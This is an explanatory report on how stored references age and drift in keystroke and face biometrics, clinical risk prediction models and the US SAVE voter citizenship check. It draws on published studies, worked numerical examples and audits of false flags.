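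The only difference in ageing rate that Parkinson and colleagues regard as well supported is that the recurrent network's error grew more slowly than the distance measure's. This result depends on capping extreme timings in the data, as they did for the figures in the table. Without the cap, the recurrent network's EER rose by 12.7 points and the distance measure's by 10.3. The recurrent network was the more accurate of the two at every gap. The Transformer network had the lowest EER with or without the cap, which supports the researchers' advice to choose a matcher for its initial accuracy and deal with ageing by re-enrolling people.

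At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, these matchers all rejected 80% to 95% of genuine attempts, too many for a real login page. The participants all came from one institution and switched to their own computers in week 5, and the study had no breakdown by age or typing skill. Eight weeks is also too short to show whether the decline continues or levels off.

### Ways to keep a template current

No rule for updating templates is widely accepted, according to *Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023). The simplest option is to re-enrol everyone on a schedule. In the typing study, the Transformer network's equal error rate (EER) averaged 22.2% over gaps of one to seven weeks. Re-enrolling people every four weeks would limit the gap to four weeks and lower the average to 20.6%. Weekly re-enrolment would lower it to 18.4%, but few users would tolerate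 enrolling that often.

Re-enrolment also takes staff time, and a fixed schedule misses changes that happen between appointments. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (Orrù, Marcialis and Roli, 2019) gives the examples of a scratch, a suntan, new glasses and a different beard.

Moving the threshold takes no time from users, but it can't restore a matcher's ability to tell owners from impostors. Even with a separate threshold for each time gap, the best matcher in the typing study had an EER of 25.5% after seven weeks.

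In a supervised update, the system learns a new sample only after the user has proved their identity in some other way. Windows Hello, for example, asks for a PIN or password before it updates a face template (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019, *Biometric Backdoors*). This adds a small step for the user, and the update can be trusted only if the PIN or password has stayed secret.

An operator can also keep several templates of one person, such as one with glasses and one without, or an old one and a recent one. Some systems use a sliding window, in which each new sample replaces the oldest. Others use a growing window, which adds new samples without removing old ones. A growing window preserves more of the person's normal variation, but it also keeps every sample added by mistake.

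### How self-updating works and fails

In self-updating, the software learns from samples that it has itself accepted, without asking anyone to confirm them. Orrù and colleagues describe the basic procedure as follows:

1. Enrol the person under supervision and store at least one template. The person's stored templates form a gallery.
2. Use the galleries to choose an update threshold, usually stricter than the threshold for letting someone in.
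3. Collect a batch of new samples during normal use.
4. Compare each sample with the stored templates, and add it to the gallery if it is close enough to at least one of them.
5. Discard the other samples.
6. Recalculate the update threshold and repeat with the next batch.

The procedure fails when a person changes too much between visits. Suppose a gate accepts scores above 50, and its software adds pictures that score above 70 to the gallery. A man who usually scores 85 grows a full beard during a long absence and returns with a score of 60. The gate opens, but the software discards the picture. Some years later, ageing has lowered his score by another 12 points, to 48, and the gate rejects him. By then the camera may have photographed his bearded face hundreds of times without the software adding any of the pictures. If he had used the gate every day while the beard was growing, each picture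 would have resembled a recent one closely enough to be added.

Template updating also fails when the software adds an impostor's picture to the gallery. Suppose the man's brother scores 72 against the original template, so the gate lets him in and adds his picture. From then on, the software compares him with his own picture, and he gets in easily every time. People who resemble the brother may also start to match, even if they look nothing like the man.

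Raising the update threshold to 80 would have kept the brother's picture out of the gallery, but the software would then ignore even more of the owner's own changes. Lowering it to 55 would have captured the beard but made mistakes like the one with the brother more likely. Developers face the same dilemma if they retrain an AI monitor on its own labels.

Giot and colleagues propose a measure for each failure:

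impostor update selection rate = impostor samples learned ÷ impostor samples tested

genuine update miss rate = genuine samples not learned ÷ genuine samples tested

A system that never updates its template learns from 0% of impostor samples, but its miss rate for genuine samples is 100%. The best miss rate isn't necessarily zero, because some genuine samples are too poor to be worth learning.

The harm from learning a given share of impostor samples depends on how often impostors try. Suppose a system learns 5% of impostor samples and fails to learn 40% of genuine ones. If 300 of 1,000 attempts come from impostors, it learns 15 impostor samples and 420 genuine ones, so 3.4% of the samples it learns are from impostors. If only 10 of the 1,000 attempts come from impostors, that share is below 0.1%. Giot and colleagues used 30% impostor samples in their experiments, a far higher share than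 is likely on a personal phone.

### Measured gains and losses

Giot and colleagues tested nine updating methods on data from 51 people who had each typed a password 400 times over eight sessions. The best methods overall kept two references for each person, one with a sliding window and one with a growing window, and combined the two scores. Not updating came last. Methods that reduced wrongful rejections over time tended to increase false matches, and no method was best on both. The overall ranking added up each method's ranks on several measures, which gives false matches and wrongful rejections equal weight, although the right weighting would probably differ between a bank and a gym.

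In *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (2012), the same team, Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, showed that the way researchers report an experiment can change its apparent result. They calculated error rates in three ways from a single set of typing scores. Reporting each session separately showed a rapid decline in performance. Averaging each session with all the earlier ones made the decline look mild, and pooling all the sessions into one number hid it. For example, if the EER in four sessions is 10%, 14%, 18% and 22%, the running averages are 10%, 12%, 14% and 16%, so the error appears to grow half as fast. The order of the attempts also matters, because a gallery already updated with many genuine samples is harder to contaminate than one exposed to impostors first.

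The clearest figures for faces come from a test on 46 people who had photographed themselves daily and posted the results on YouTube. In *Are Adaptive Face Recognition Systems still Necessary?*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2020) used each person's first five pictures as the gallery and split the rest, which covered up to 12 years, into nine chronological batches. After each update, they measured the equal error rate (EER) on the next batch. The "selected templates" method extends self-updating by keeping, after each batch, only the five pictures closest to the centre of that person's cluster.

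| Face software | No update | Plain self-update | Selected templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaceNet, 128 numbers per face | 2.54% | 2.70% | 0.62% |
| FaceNet, 512 numbers per face | 15.78% | 16.58% | 8.94% |
| BSIF, an older hand-designed method | 16.50% | 18.28% | 7.12% |

Plain self-updating was slightly worse than no updating for all three programs, though the differences were small compared with the variation between batches. The share of impostor pictures in the galleries grew over time, which probably explains the worse results. Choosing the most typical pictures cut the error by two-fifths to three-quarters.

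That gain probably came from replacing poor original galleries rather than from correcting for ageing. There was little ageing to correct. Without any update, the EER of the 128-number FaceNet fell from 3.51% on the first batch to an average of 2.54% on the later ones, and the other two programs also did better on the later batches. Someone's first five daily pictures may all show the same haircut in the same light, while selection from hundreds of pictures can find more typical ones. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare the updated gallery with five well-chosen pictures from the person's first few months.

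Orrù and colleagues also conclude that automatic selection works better than a human operator. But they simulated the operator by picking at random from the pictures the software had already assigned to each person. A real operator would probably notice a picture of somebody else.

In their 2019 experiments, which limited each person to between four and seven templates, methods that kept the most typical pictures had almost no impostors in their galleries. A method that kept the most varied pictures collected many impostors, because a person's most unusual pictures are the most likely to resemble someone else. The experiments put the pictures into batches at random, so they cannot show how well any method follows a face over time.

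In the 2019 article, the researchers wrote that they knew of no real face verification product that updated itself, although Apple had announced a phone that did so two years earlier. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, a phone with Face ID may keep the new template after a successful match, but only for a limited number of further matches. If the phone narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored data. It deletes this capture after a limited number of matches, or sooner if the user stops matching it.

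This design addresses both failures of self-updating. The passcode lets the phone learn a changed face that plain self-updating would discard, and the expiry limits how long a wrong template can cause errors. Apple says the updates help the phone handle dramatic changes in facial hair or makeup, but its description doesn't give error rates with and without them.

Software changes require a different kind of update. Help Net Security's *How Apple’s Face ID works, learns, and protects* reports that Apple said at the iPhone X launch that the phone could run its stored enrolment pictures through a new version of the neural network. This keeps the template compatible with the software, much as realigning an activation probe is meant to do after a model update, but it doesn't capture changes in the user's face since the pictures were taken.

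### Deliberate corruption

A system that learns from use also gives attackers a way to alter its templates. *Poisoning adaptive biometric systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) showed that an attacker could gradually corrupt the galleries of a simple self-updating face recognition system, either to impersonate the owner or to lock them out. *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) found the same weakness under more realistic assumptions, in systems with several templates per person and other matchers. Lovisotto and colleagues later demonstrated the weakness in modern neural networks.

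Lovisotto and colleagues also tested a defence that checks whether successive updates keep moving the template in one direction. It detected more than 99% of attacks after two corrupted samples. Its EER was 7% to 14%, so at the equal-error threshold it would wrongly flag that share of legitimate updates. These false alarms may mostly affect people whose faces are changing, since a growing beard also moves a template steadily in one direction. In *Adversarial biometric recognition*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues work through another countermeasure for self-updating face systems.

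Supervised updating offers some protection because an attacker would also need the PIN. Scheduled re-enrolment in front of an official is even safer, provided the official checks the person's identity.

### Do official renewal intervals match the evidence?

A passport's validity limits how old the reference at a border gate can be. American and British passports last ten years for people aged 16 or over when they are issued, and five years for younger children. Both countries had ten-year passports before they had automatic gates, so they can't have based the period on match scores.

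The studies of police photographs support keeping an adult's reference photo for ten years fairly well if the software and pictures are good, although with one matcher, 99% of people stayed above the match threshold for only 5.5 years.

Five years may be too long for a child's passport to remain valid. In the study of American schoolchildren, MagFace rejected about one genuine comparison in eight when the photograph was 4.5 to 6 years old, though ArcFace did much better on photographs of Indian children. Ten years may also be too long for a 16-year-old's passport, because NIST found higher error rates for people who enrolled as teenagers. None of these studies reports results for 16-year-olds alone.

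Aadhaar, India's national identity system, requires children to update their biometrics on a schedule. Children under five enrol with only a photograph because their fingerprints and irises "are not mature at that age", according to UIDAI (2025), the agency that runs the system. At five they must provide fingerprints, iris images and a new photograph. If they have not done so by the age of seven, UIDAI may deactivate their number. Government of Goa's *UIDAI Calls on Schools for Timely Aadhaar Mandatory Biometric Updates* (2025) mentions a second compulsory update at fifteen.

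The update at five is a first enrolment for fingerprints and irises, so studies of ageing are less useful for judging whether five is the right age than for judging the ten-year interval that follows. For irises, that interval is plausible but untested, since the children's iris study covered only 8.5 years and suggested re-enrolling the youngest at ten to twelve. For faces, ten years looks too long, because MagFace rejected 20% to 37% of genuine comparisons 6.5 to 8 years after children enrolled at around five. Neither of the fingerprint studies described earlier reports how well a five-year-old's prints match at fifteen. An extra update at about ten would fit the evidence on faces and irises better than the present schedule.

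Many Indian children have not completed even the existing updates. About 170 million updates were outstanding in September 2025, when UIDAI began holding camps in schools. UIDAI (2026) reports that the camps had updated about 12 million children's records by March 2026, using at least 4,000 machines. At that pace, the camps alone would need about seven years to clear the backlog, not counting children who turn five or fifteen in the meantime. In October 2026, about 25 million children in Uttar Pradesh still had an update to complete, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

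*Free Biometric Update for Childrens Aadhaar Until 2027* (Chundawat, 2026) reports that the government waived the 100-rupee update fee for children aged 7 to 15 from October 2025 and will keep updates free until 30 September 2027. Deactivation is harder to justify on the evidence about ageing. When UIDAI deactivates a child's number, the child fails every check, rather than only some as with an old template, and children need Aadhaar for some scholarships and entrance exams.

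## One model tested on successive populations

Demographic drift can raise a system's error rate even if every template is new, because the overall rate is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of users.

Suppose a face gate wrongly rejects 1% of adults and 10% of children. If children make up 5% of travellers, the overall false non-match rate (FNMR) is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

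If children's share grows to 30%, the overall rate becomes

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% = 3.7%

New photographs would not help, because the old ones still work as well as before. Even if better software cut both groups' rates by a fifth, the overall rate would be about 3%, twice the original. An operator who saw only the total would blame the software. Calculating the FNMR separately for adults and children would show the cause.

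The best-documented cases come from hospitals, which can run one risk model on successive years of patients and later learn what happened to them.

### What damages ranking and what damages calibration

A clinical risk model estimates a patient's probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days. Its developers fit weights to the records of past patients, and those weights are the stored reference. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome.

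*Perioperative risk scores* describes two common calibration checks. Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall outcome rate. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread correctly. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. For example, patients with a predicted risk near 100% might have the outcome only 75% of the time.

In a hypothetical hospital, a model correctly predicts a 5% risk of a complication for 800 patients and a 30% risk for another 200. The predicted total is therefore 40 + 60 = 100 complications. The table shows what happens if the hospital changes while the same model stays in use.

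| Change | Complications predicted | Complications observed | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.72 |
| The 800 low-risk patients go elsewhere | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Better care halves everyone's risk | 100 | 50 | 0.71 |
| A new treatment cuts the 30% risk to 5% | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

When the low-risk patients leave, every prediction is still correct, but the model cannot rank the remaining patients because they all have the same predicted risk. The effect is milder in real cases. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 heart-disease models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64 on new patients. About a third of that fall arose because the new patients were more alike.

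Halving everyone's risk makes the outcome rarer, which severely damages calibration but barely affects ranking. The simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* gave the same result. As the outcome rate changed, average predictions moved further from the actual rate, but ranking and slope remained stable. The new treatment in the last row changes how inputs relate to outcomes, which damages both ranking and calibration. The total number of complications also falls to 50 in that case, so a hospital can't tell from the total whether its model still ranks patients correctly.

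Both problems can occur in the same service at once. *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* tested two models on later years of an online therapy programme. The model for completing treatment still ranked people modestly well, and its main error was overestimating the completion rate, which had fallen. The model for early dropout ranked people less well, and its probabilities were no more accurate than assigning everyone the average dropout rate.

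### Outcomes that became rarer

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) is the classic study of calibration drift. The researchers trained several kinds of model on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUC stayed near 0.75 throughout, while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and every model increasingly overestimated the risk.

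Sharon Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), links the growing overestimates to the falling outcome rate. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than regression models. In the kidney models, this difference appeared when the relationships between inputs and outcomes changed. In models of death after admission, the more flexible methods also drifted less when the mix of patients changed.

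EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated mortality in Britain and Ireland by a factor of 1.4 at the start of the period 2001–2011 and 2.7 at the end. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6% because patients were getting older and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Better care may have both prevented the extra deaths the model predicted and made surgeons willing to operate on riskier patients.

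Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. They calculated the score for over five million veterans a year and flagged the top tenth. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of flagged veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms.

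Nearly all of that decline follows from the outcome rate falling from 3.76% to 2.97% while the score still flagged a tenth of veterans. In 2016 the score caught 48% of the outcomes. If it had caught the same share in 2020, about 14.4% of flagged veterans would have had the outcome, almost the observed figure. The AUC was also stable, although predicted risks were wrong for the highest-risk patients. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic. Some of the later fall may reflect sick veterans staying away from hospital, in which case the score was still an accurate measure of their health.

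### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts from a widely used sepsis model, and the hospital paused the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered alerts each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%.

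Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients instead of 10,159, raising the alert rate from 9% to 14%. The absence of those patients can therefore explain at most that much of the rise in the rate, and none of the increase in total alerts. The rest must have come from new patients or from changes among those who stayed.

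This episode shows that a change in patients can overwhelm staff with alerts within weeks, whether or not the model is wrong. Later articles often cite it as a failure of the model, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for people who were dangerously ill.

### Different changes for women and men

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, using veterans' operations in 2013, and tested them every quarter until 2023. The study used 1.74 million cases in all. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the period.

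The rising share of women did not cause the decline in accuracy. The models were initially 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, so this change should have raised overall accuracy by up to half a point. Instead, accuracy fell for both sexes in all three models, and the gap between women and men widened.

The models were more accurate for women because women had fewer complications and the models were better at recognising those who would not have one. But among patients who did have a complication, the models initially identified a smaller share of women than of men, by 14 percentage points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would have missed this gap.

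The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. The readmission model's performance declined overall, but its racial gaps stayed about the same. There were too few Asian and Native American patients to make these comparisons for them.

A smaller gap between groups doesn't always mean a model has improved. The pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Recalibration then helped men more than women and widened the gap again, so someone looking only at the gap would have concluded that recalibration did harm.

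### Models that hardly decayed

A model's ability to rank patients by risk often lasts for years. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on Hong Kong patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 data. The signs that a patient is close to death probably change little in a decade. However, AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted risks were still correct.

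In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found no significant year-to-year change in AUC for models predicting sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They also reported no surge in alerts during the pandemic. Most of the researchers worked for the software company Dedalus HealthCare, and they were testing their own models.

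At one of the hospitals, however, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose steadily from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis did not become more common. The increase began before COVID-19. The researchers suggest that patient records had grown longer, which gave the model more information that could trigger an alert.

Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium but held for kidney injury, possibly because the researchers identified the conditions differently. They used a fixed rule based on laboratory values for kidney injury, and diagnosis codes that staff entered at discharge for sepsis and delirium. Coding habits change more easily than laboratory rules, so the recorded diagnoses could change even if the patients and the model stayed the same.

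Some reports of stability rest on too few cases. *Early prediction of anastomotic leakage within 24 h* reports good calibration even though the leak rate after bowel surgery fell from 9.8% to 2.8%. However, the later group contained only seven leaks, and Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 100 to 200 cases for such a test.

A model can be poorly calibrated on new patients even when nothing has changed. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a stable outcome rate, stable patient characteristics and an AUC of 0.88, but a calibration slope of only 0.58. A slope that far below 1 means the predictions were too extreme. Fitting the original data too closely can also cause this, so the model may have been miscalibrated from the start.

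### Detecting drift before the outcomes arrive

A hospital has to wait for outcomes before it can check a model's calibration directly. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) covers four models in use at a large healthcare organisation. Outcomes arrived after one to three days for a model that predicted transfers to intensive care, and after two to eight weeks for one that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. The models were not altered during the 18 to 24 months of observation.

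| Model | AUC before use | AUC after month 6 | Slope before use | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope after month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis models, calibration worsened within six months, when the AUC had fallen by only 0.01. The scan model's AUC fell the most even though its calibration slope stayed closest to 1, so a hospital has to monitor both calibration and AUC.

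Calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs than with patients' demographics. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when the model ran. A computer can count missing values immediately, and Kopanitsa recommends using these counts as an early warning. The study can't establish that missing data caused the decline in calibration, and demographics had little time to change in two years. The hospital systems are also anonymous, which makes the results hard for others to check.

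Another approach compares the model's outputs on new patients with its outputs on earlier ones. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals, using a statistical test on a moving 14-day window. The test flagged differences between age groups but not between women and men. It detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, but not the replacement of a third blood test by a more sensitive version. It also flagged April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19.

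*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from summaries of new patients, such as their average risk score. Such methods cannot detect every change. In the invented hospital, halving everyone's risk leaves the inputs and the model's outputs unchanged, so only the outcomes can reveal the problem.

When outcomes arrive, software can keep a running estimate of a model's calibration. In their surgery study, Davis and colleagues used a program that compares older and newer prediction errors and raises an alarm when the errors grow. The program also identifies which recent patients reflect current conditions, and they used those patients' data to correct the model.

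### When an alert prevents the outcome

A model can appear less accurate than it is when doctors act on its alerts and prevent the outcomes it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those flagged would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 20 of the 100 flagged patients then deteriorate, so the alerts appear to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model appears to have caught 50% of cases (20 of 40) when it really caught 67% (40 of 60).

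Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction for this. If P(A) is the share of patients with an alert and E is the change in the overall outcome rate that the model causes, then

true share of correct alerts = observed share − E ÷ P(A)

In the example, E is −0.02 because the alerts prevent 20 outcomes among 1,000 patients. The corrected share is 0.20 + (0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40. In the researchers' simulations, the uncorrected share was about 65% too low when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, and the correction recovered the true value.

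E is hard to estimate because doing so requires knowing how well the treatment works and accounting for every reason doctors treat some patients and not others. A hospital could instead hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients, which gives a clean measurement but may deny those patients help. Tracking death rates is easier, but they also change with the seasons and with new treatments. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, provided the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

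### What recalibration and retraining recovered

Recalibration keeps the model's weights and adjusts its final probabilities, usually with a formula such as

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p ÷ (1 − p)). Changing a raises or lowers all the predictions, and changing b alters their spread. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order, so recalibration can't repair ranking. It would mostly fix the invented hospital where everyone's risk halved. Where the new treatment removed the difference between patients, it could at best give everybody a 5% risk, which is accurate but no help in deciding whom to watch. Recalibration also can't fix the veterans' score, because that score flags a fixed tenth of patients by rank.

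In the surgery study, recalibration stabilised the predicted risks of death and pneumonia but did not restore accuracy. For readmission, it restored both stability and accuracy after six updates, but the model then identified fewer of the patients who were readmitted. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covers a faster-changing case, COVID-19 in New York. Its models checked their calibration after every 500 patients, using data from the latest 2,000, and stayed calibrated through successive waves.

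Retraining fits new weights, so it can improve ranking too. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Perth, Australia, and simulated its use until 2023 (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). Without retraining, its average AUC was 0.875, slightly higher than in the training period, but its average calibration error rose from 1.2 to 4.7 percentage points. Its forecast of the hospital's bed needs was off by 7.4 beds a day.

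Retraining every three months and every six months worked about equally well, cutting the bed error to between 4 and 4.5 and raising the AUC to 0.89. Bed forecasts still got worse over the years, perhaps because Williams and colleagues retrained on all the earlier data each time, which diluted the effect of recent changes. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a similar benefit for children, with a calibration error of 3.1 points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without retraining.

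Updating can also make calibration worse. In the survival simulations, when the outcome rate was constant, the updated models were less well calibrated than the unchanged one because each update fitted the model to chance variation. This supports the 2017 kidney study's advice to update when performance changes quickly, and not only on a fixed schedule. The Toronto researchers also found that updates triggered by detected shifts worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They report that, during the pandemic, the AUC was 0.44 higher with these triggered updates than with an unchanged model, which is hard to believe. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the unchanged model's AUC would have been at most 0.56, little better than guessing. Most of the other hospital models kept nearly all of their ranking ability.

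## Audits and case reports of outdated records

A government office that checks people against old records may never learn which people it flagged by mistake, because a wrongly flagged person who ignores a letter looks the same as a rightly flagged one. Counting the mistakes requires investigating the flagged people one by one. Officials in several US states have done this, at least in part, for the federal system that checks voters' citizenship.

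### How SAVE looks up a voter

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. SAVE does not use machine learning. It searches several government databases for records that match a person and returns the citizenship status it finds there.

SAVE dates from 1987 and originally served agencies that pay benefits. According to *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026), election offices rarely used it before 2025 because they had to pay for each query, enter people one at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had. In 2025 USCIS dropped the fees, allowed bulk uploads, connected SAVE to Social Security and State Department data, and let officials search by Social Security number.

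Emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune show the order in which the new version works:

1. An election office uploads its voters' details, including full or partial Social Security numbers.
2. SAVE checks the citizenship status in Social Security records.
3. If those records don't show a citizen, DHS searches other databases for better evidence.
4. If it finds none, the voter goes on a list of potential noncitizens.

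Social Security's citizenship records are often out of date. Immigrants commonly get a Social Security number when they start work, years before they naturalise, and for a long time the record changed only if the new citizen told the agency. In 2006 the agency's inspector general estimated that about 3.3 million people listed as noncitizens had since become citizens.

Searching other databases often fails to correct an outdated record. A USCIS official told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in DHS's own files, which SAVE could not search without the voter's immigration number. The government can therefore hold a current record and still act on the old one. At a passport gate, by contrast, the old photograph may be the only one available.

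According to The Washington Times (2026), USCIS names two common kinds of mistake. One involves children who arrived as permanent residents and later became citizens automatically through a parent, so their records are out of date. The other involves people who were born abroad as citizens and never obtained an official document. Their records were incomplete from the start rather than outdated.

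### Texas checks 18 million voters

Texas uploaded its whole roll of more than 18 million registered voters to SAVE, and in October 2025 it announced that SAVE had identified 2,724 potential noncitizens, about 15 in every 100,000. The secretary of state's office sent the names to the counties without checking them first. It told county officials to investigate, ask voters for proof of citizenship if they could not confirm it, and remove those who didn't respond.

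The number of known mistakes grew over the following year. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune requested data from all 177 counties with flagged voters and received usable data from 97. They found at least 87 citizens on the lists of 29 counties, and more than 5% of the flagged voters across the 97 counties had proved to be citizens. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state itself later counted 578 citizens, or 21% of everyone flagged.

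Texas attributed 506 of those 578 corrections to passport data that SAVE gained after the state's first search, according to a press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Seven-eighths of the known errors therefore came from a gap in the data that USCIS was already closing. If Texas had waited a few months, most of these people would not have been listed.

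Even the 21% figure is a minimum. In Denton County, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not citizens, but election workers had registered them anyway. The citizenship of the remaining 58 was not established. The share of false flags is between 14%, if all 58 are noncitizens, and 83%, if all are citizens. The county's elections administrator suspected that most of the flagged voters were citizens, but removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed.

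Reported counts can change substantially, as they did in Travis County. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences. The Washington Times, citing a later filing by the county, put the number at 65.

Texas could have caught these errors by checking the names against the licensing department's records before sending them out, but it did so only afterwards. The department requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote while getting a licence. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the state told counties to reinstate anyone they had removed who had shown the department such proof. An outdated federal record caused the flag in these cases, but a procedural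 failure led to the removal.

The state also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to its attorney general. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) announced that its tracker would replace the figure of 2,724 with 117, but the first figure counts people flagged as wrongly registered, while the second counts people who may have voted illegally. About 2,030 of the flagged people are neither confirmed citizens nor suspected illegal voters. They probably include noncitizens who never voted and citizens who never replied.

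### How 98% accuracy can produce mostly false flags

Suppose a state's roll contains 100 noncitizens and 20,000 naturalised citizens, and records still list 2% of the naturalised citizens as noncitizens. A matching system flags everyone listed as a noncitizen in those records.

| Group | People | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noncitizens | 100 | 100 |
| Naturalised citizens with current records | 19,600 | 0 |
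| Naturalised citizens with stale records | 400 | 400 |

The system classifies 19,700 of these 20,100 people correctly, or 98%, but 400 of its 500 flags, or 80%, are false. If the roll also contains a million US-born citizens, none of whom the system flags, the system's accuracy rises to 99.96%, but 80% of its flags are still false.

In general, with N naturalised citizens, a share s of stale records and T noncitizens who are all flagged,

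share of flags that are false = N × s ÷ (N × s + T)

If officials corrected three-quarters of the stale records, s would fall from 2% to 0.5%, but half the flags would still be false. The share of false flags also rises when there are fewer noncitizens on the roll. With 10 noncitizens instead of 100, and s still at 2%, 98% of the flags would be false.

The government's published accuracy figure doesn't measure the share of false flags. According to The Washington Times, USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the agency lowered its target from 99% to 97%. These figures are the share of manual checks that USCIS staff completed correctly, and they exclude the automated search that produced the flags. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports wider checks, told the newspaper that 98% was good for a government programme.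 That may be true of the manual work, but a county clerk needs to know how many of the flagged people are citizens.

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, published the first systematic study of that question in December 2026. SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked. Stella reports in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* that 22% of the flagged people were citizens, and that the researchers thought the true share was probably higher. Nissenbaum (2026) notes in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that the detailed data came from four jurisdictions. The one-in-five figure applies only to flagged voters, although the article's summary line has SAVE wrongly flagging at least one in five voters. If both percentages hold generally, SAVE wrongly flags about four in every 100,000 voters it checks.

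### Other states' audits

Alabama made a similar mistake in 2024, before USCIS expanded SAVE. The state inactivated 3,251 voters because DHS had at some point given them a noncitizen identification number. At least 2,074 of them, or 64%, were eligible to vote. These numbers stay in people's files after they naturalise, so Alabama had often found the right person's record but wrongly concluded that the person was still a noncitizen. A federal judge stopped the programme that October because the law forbids systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election.

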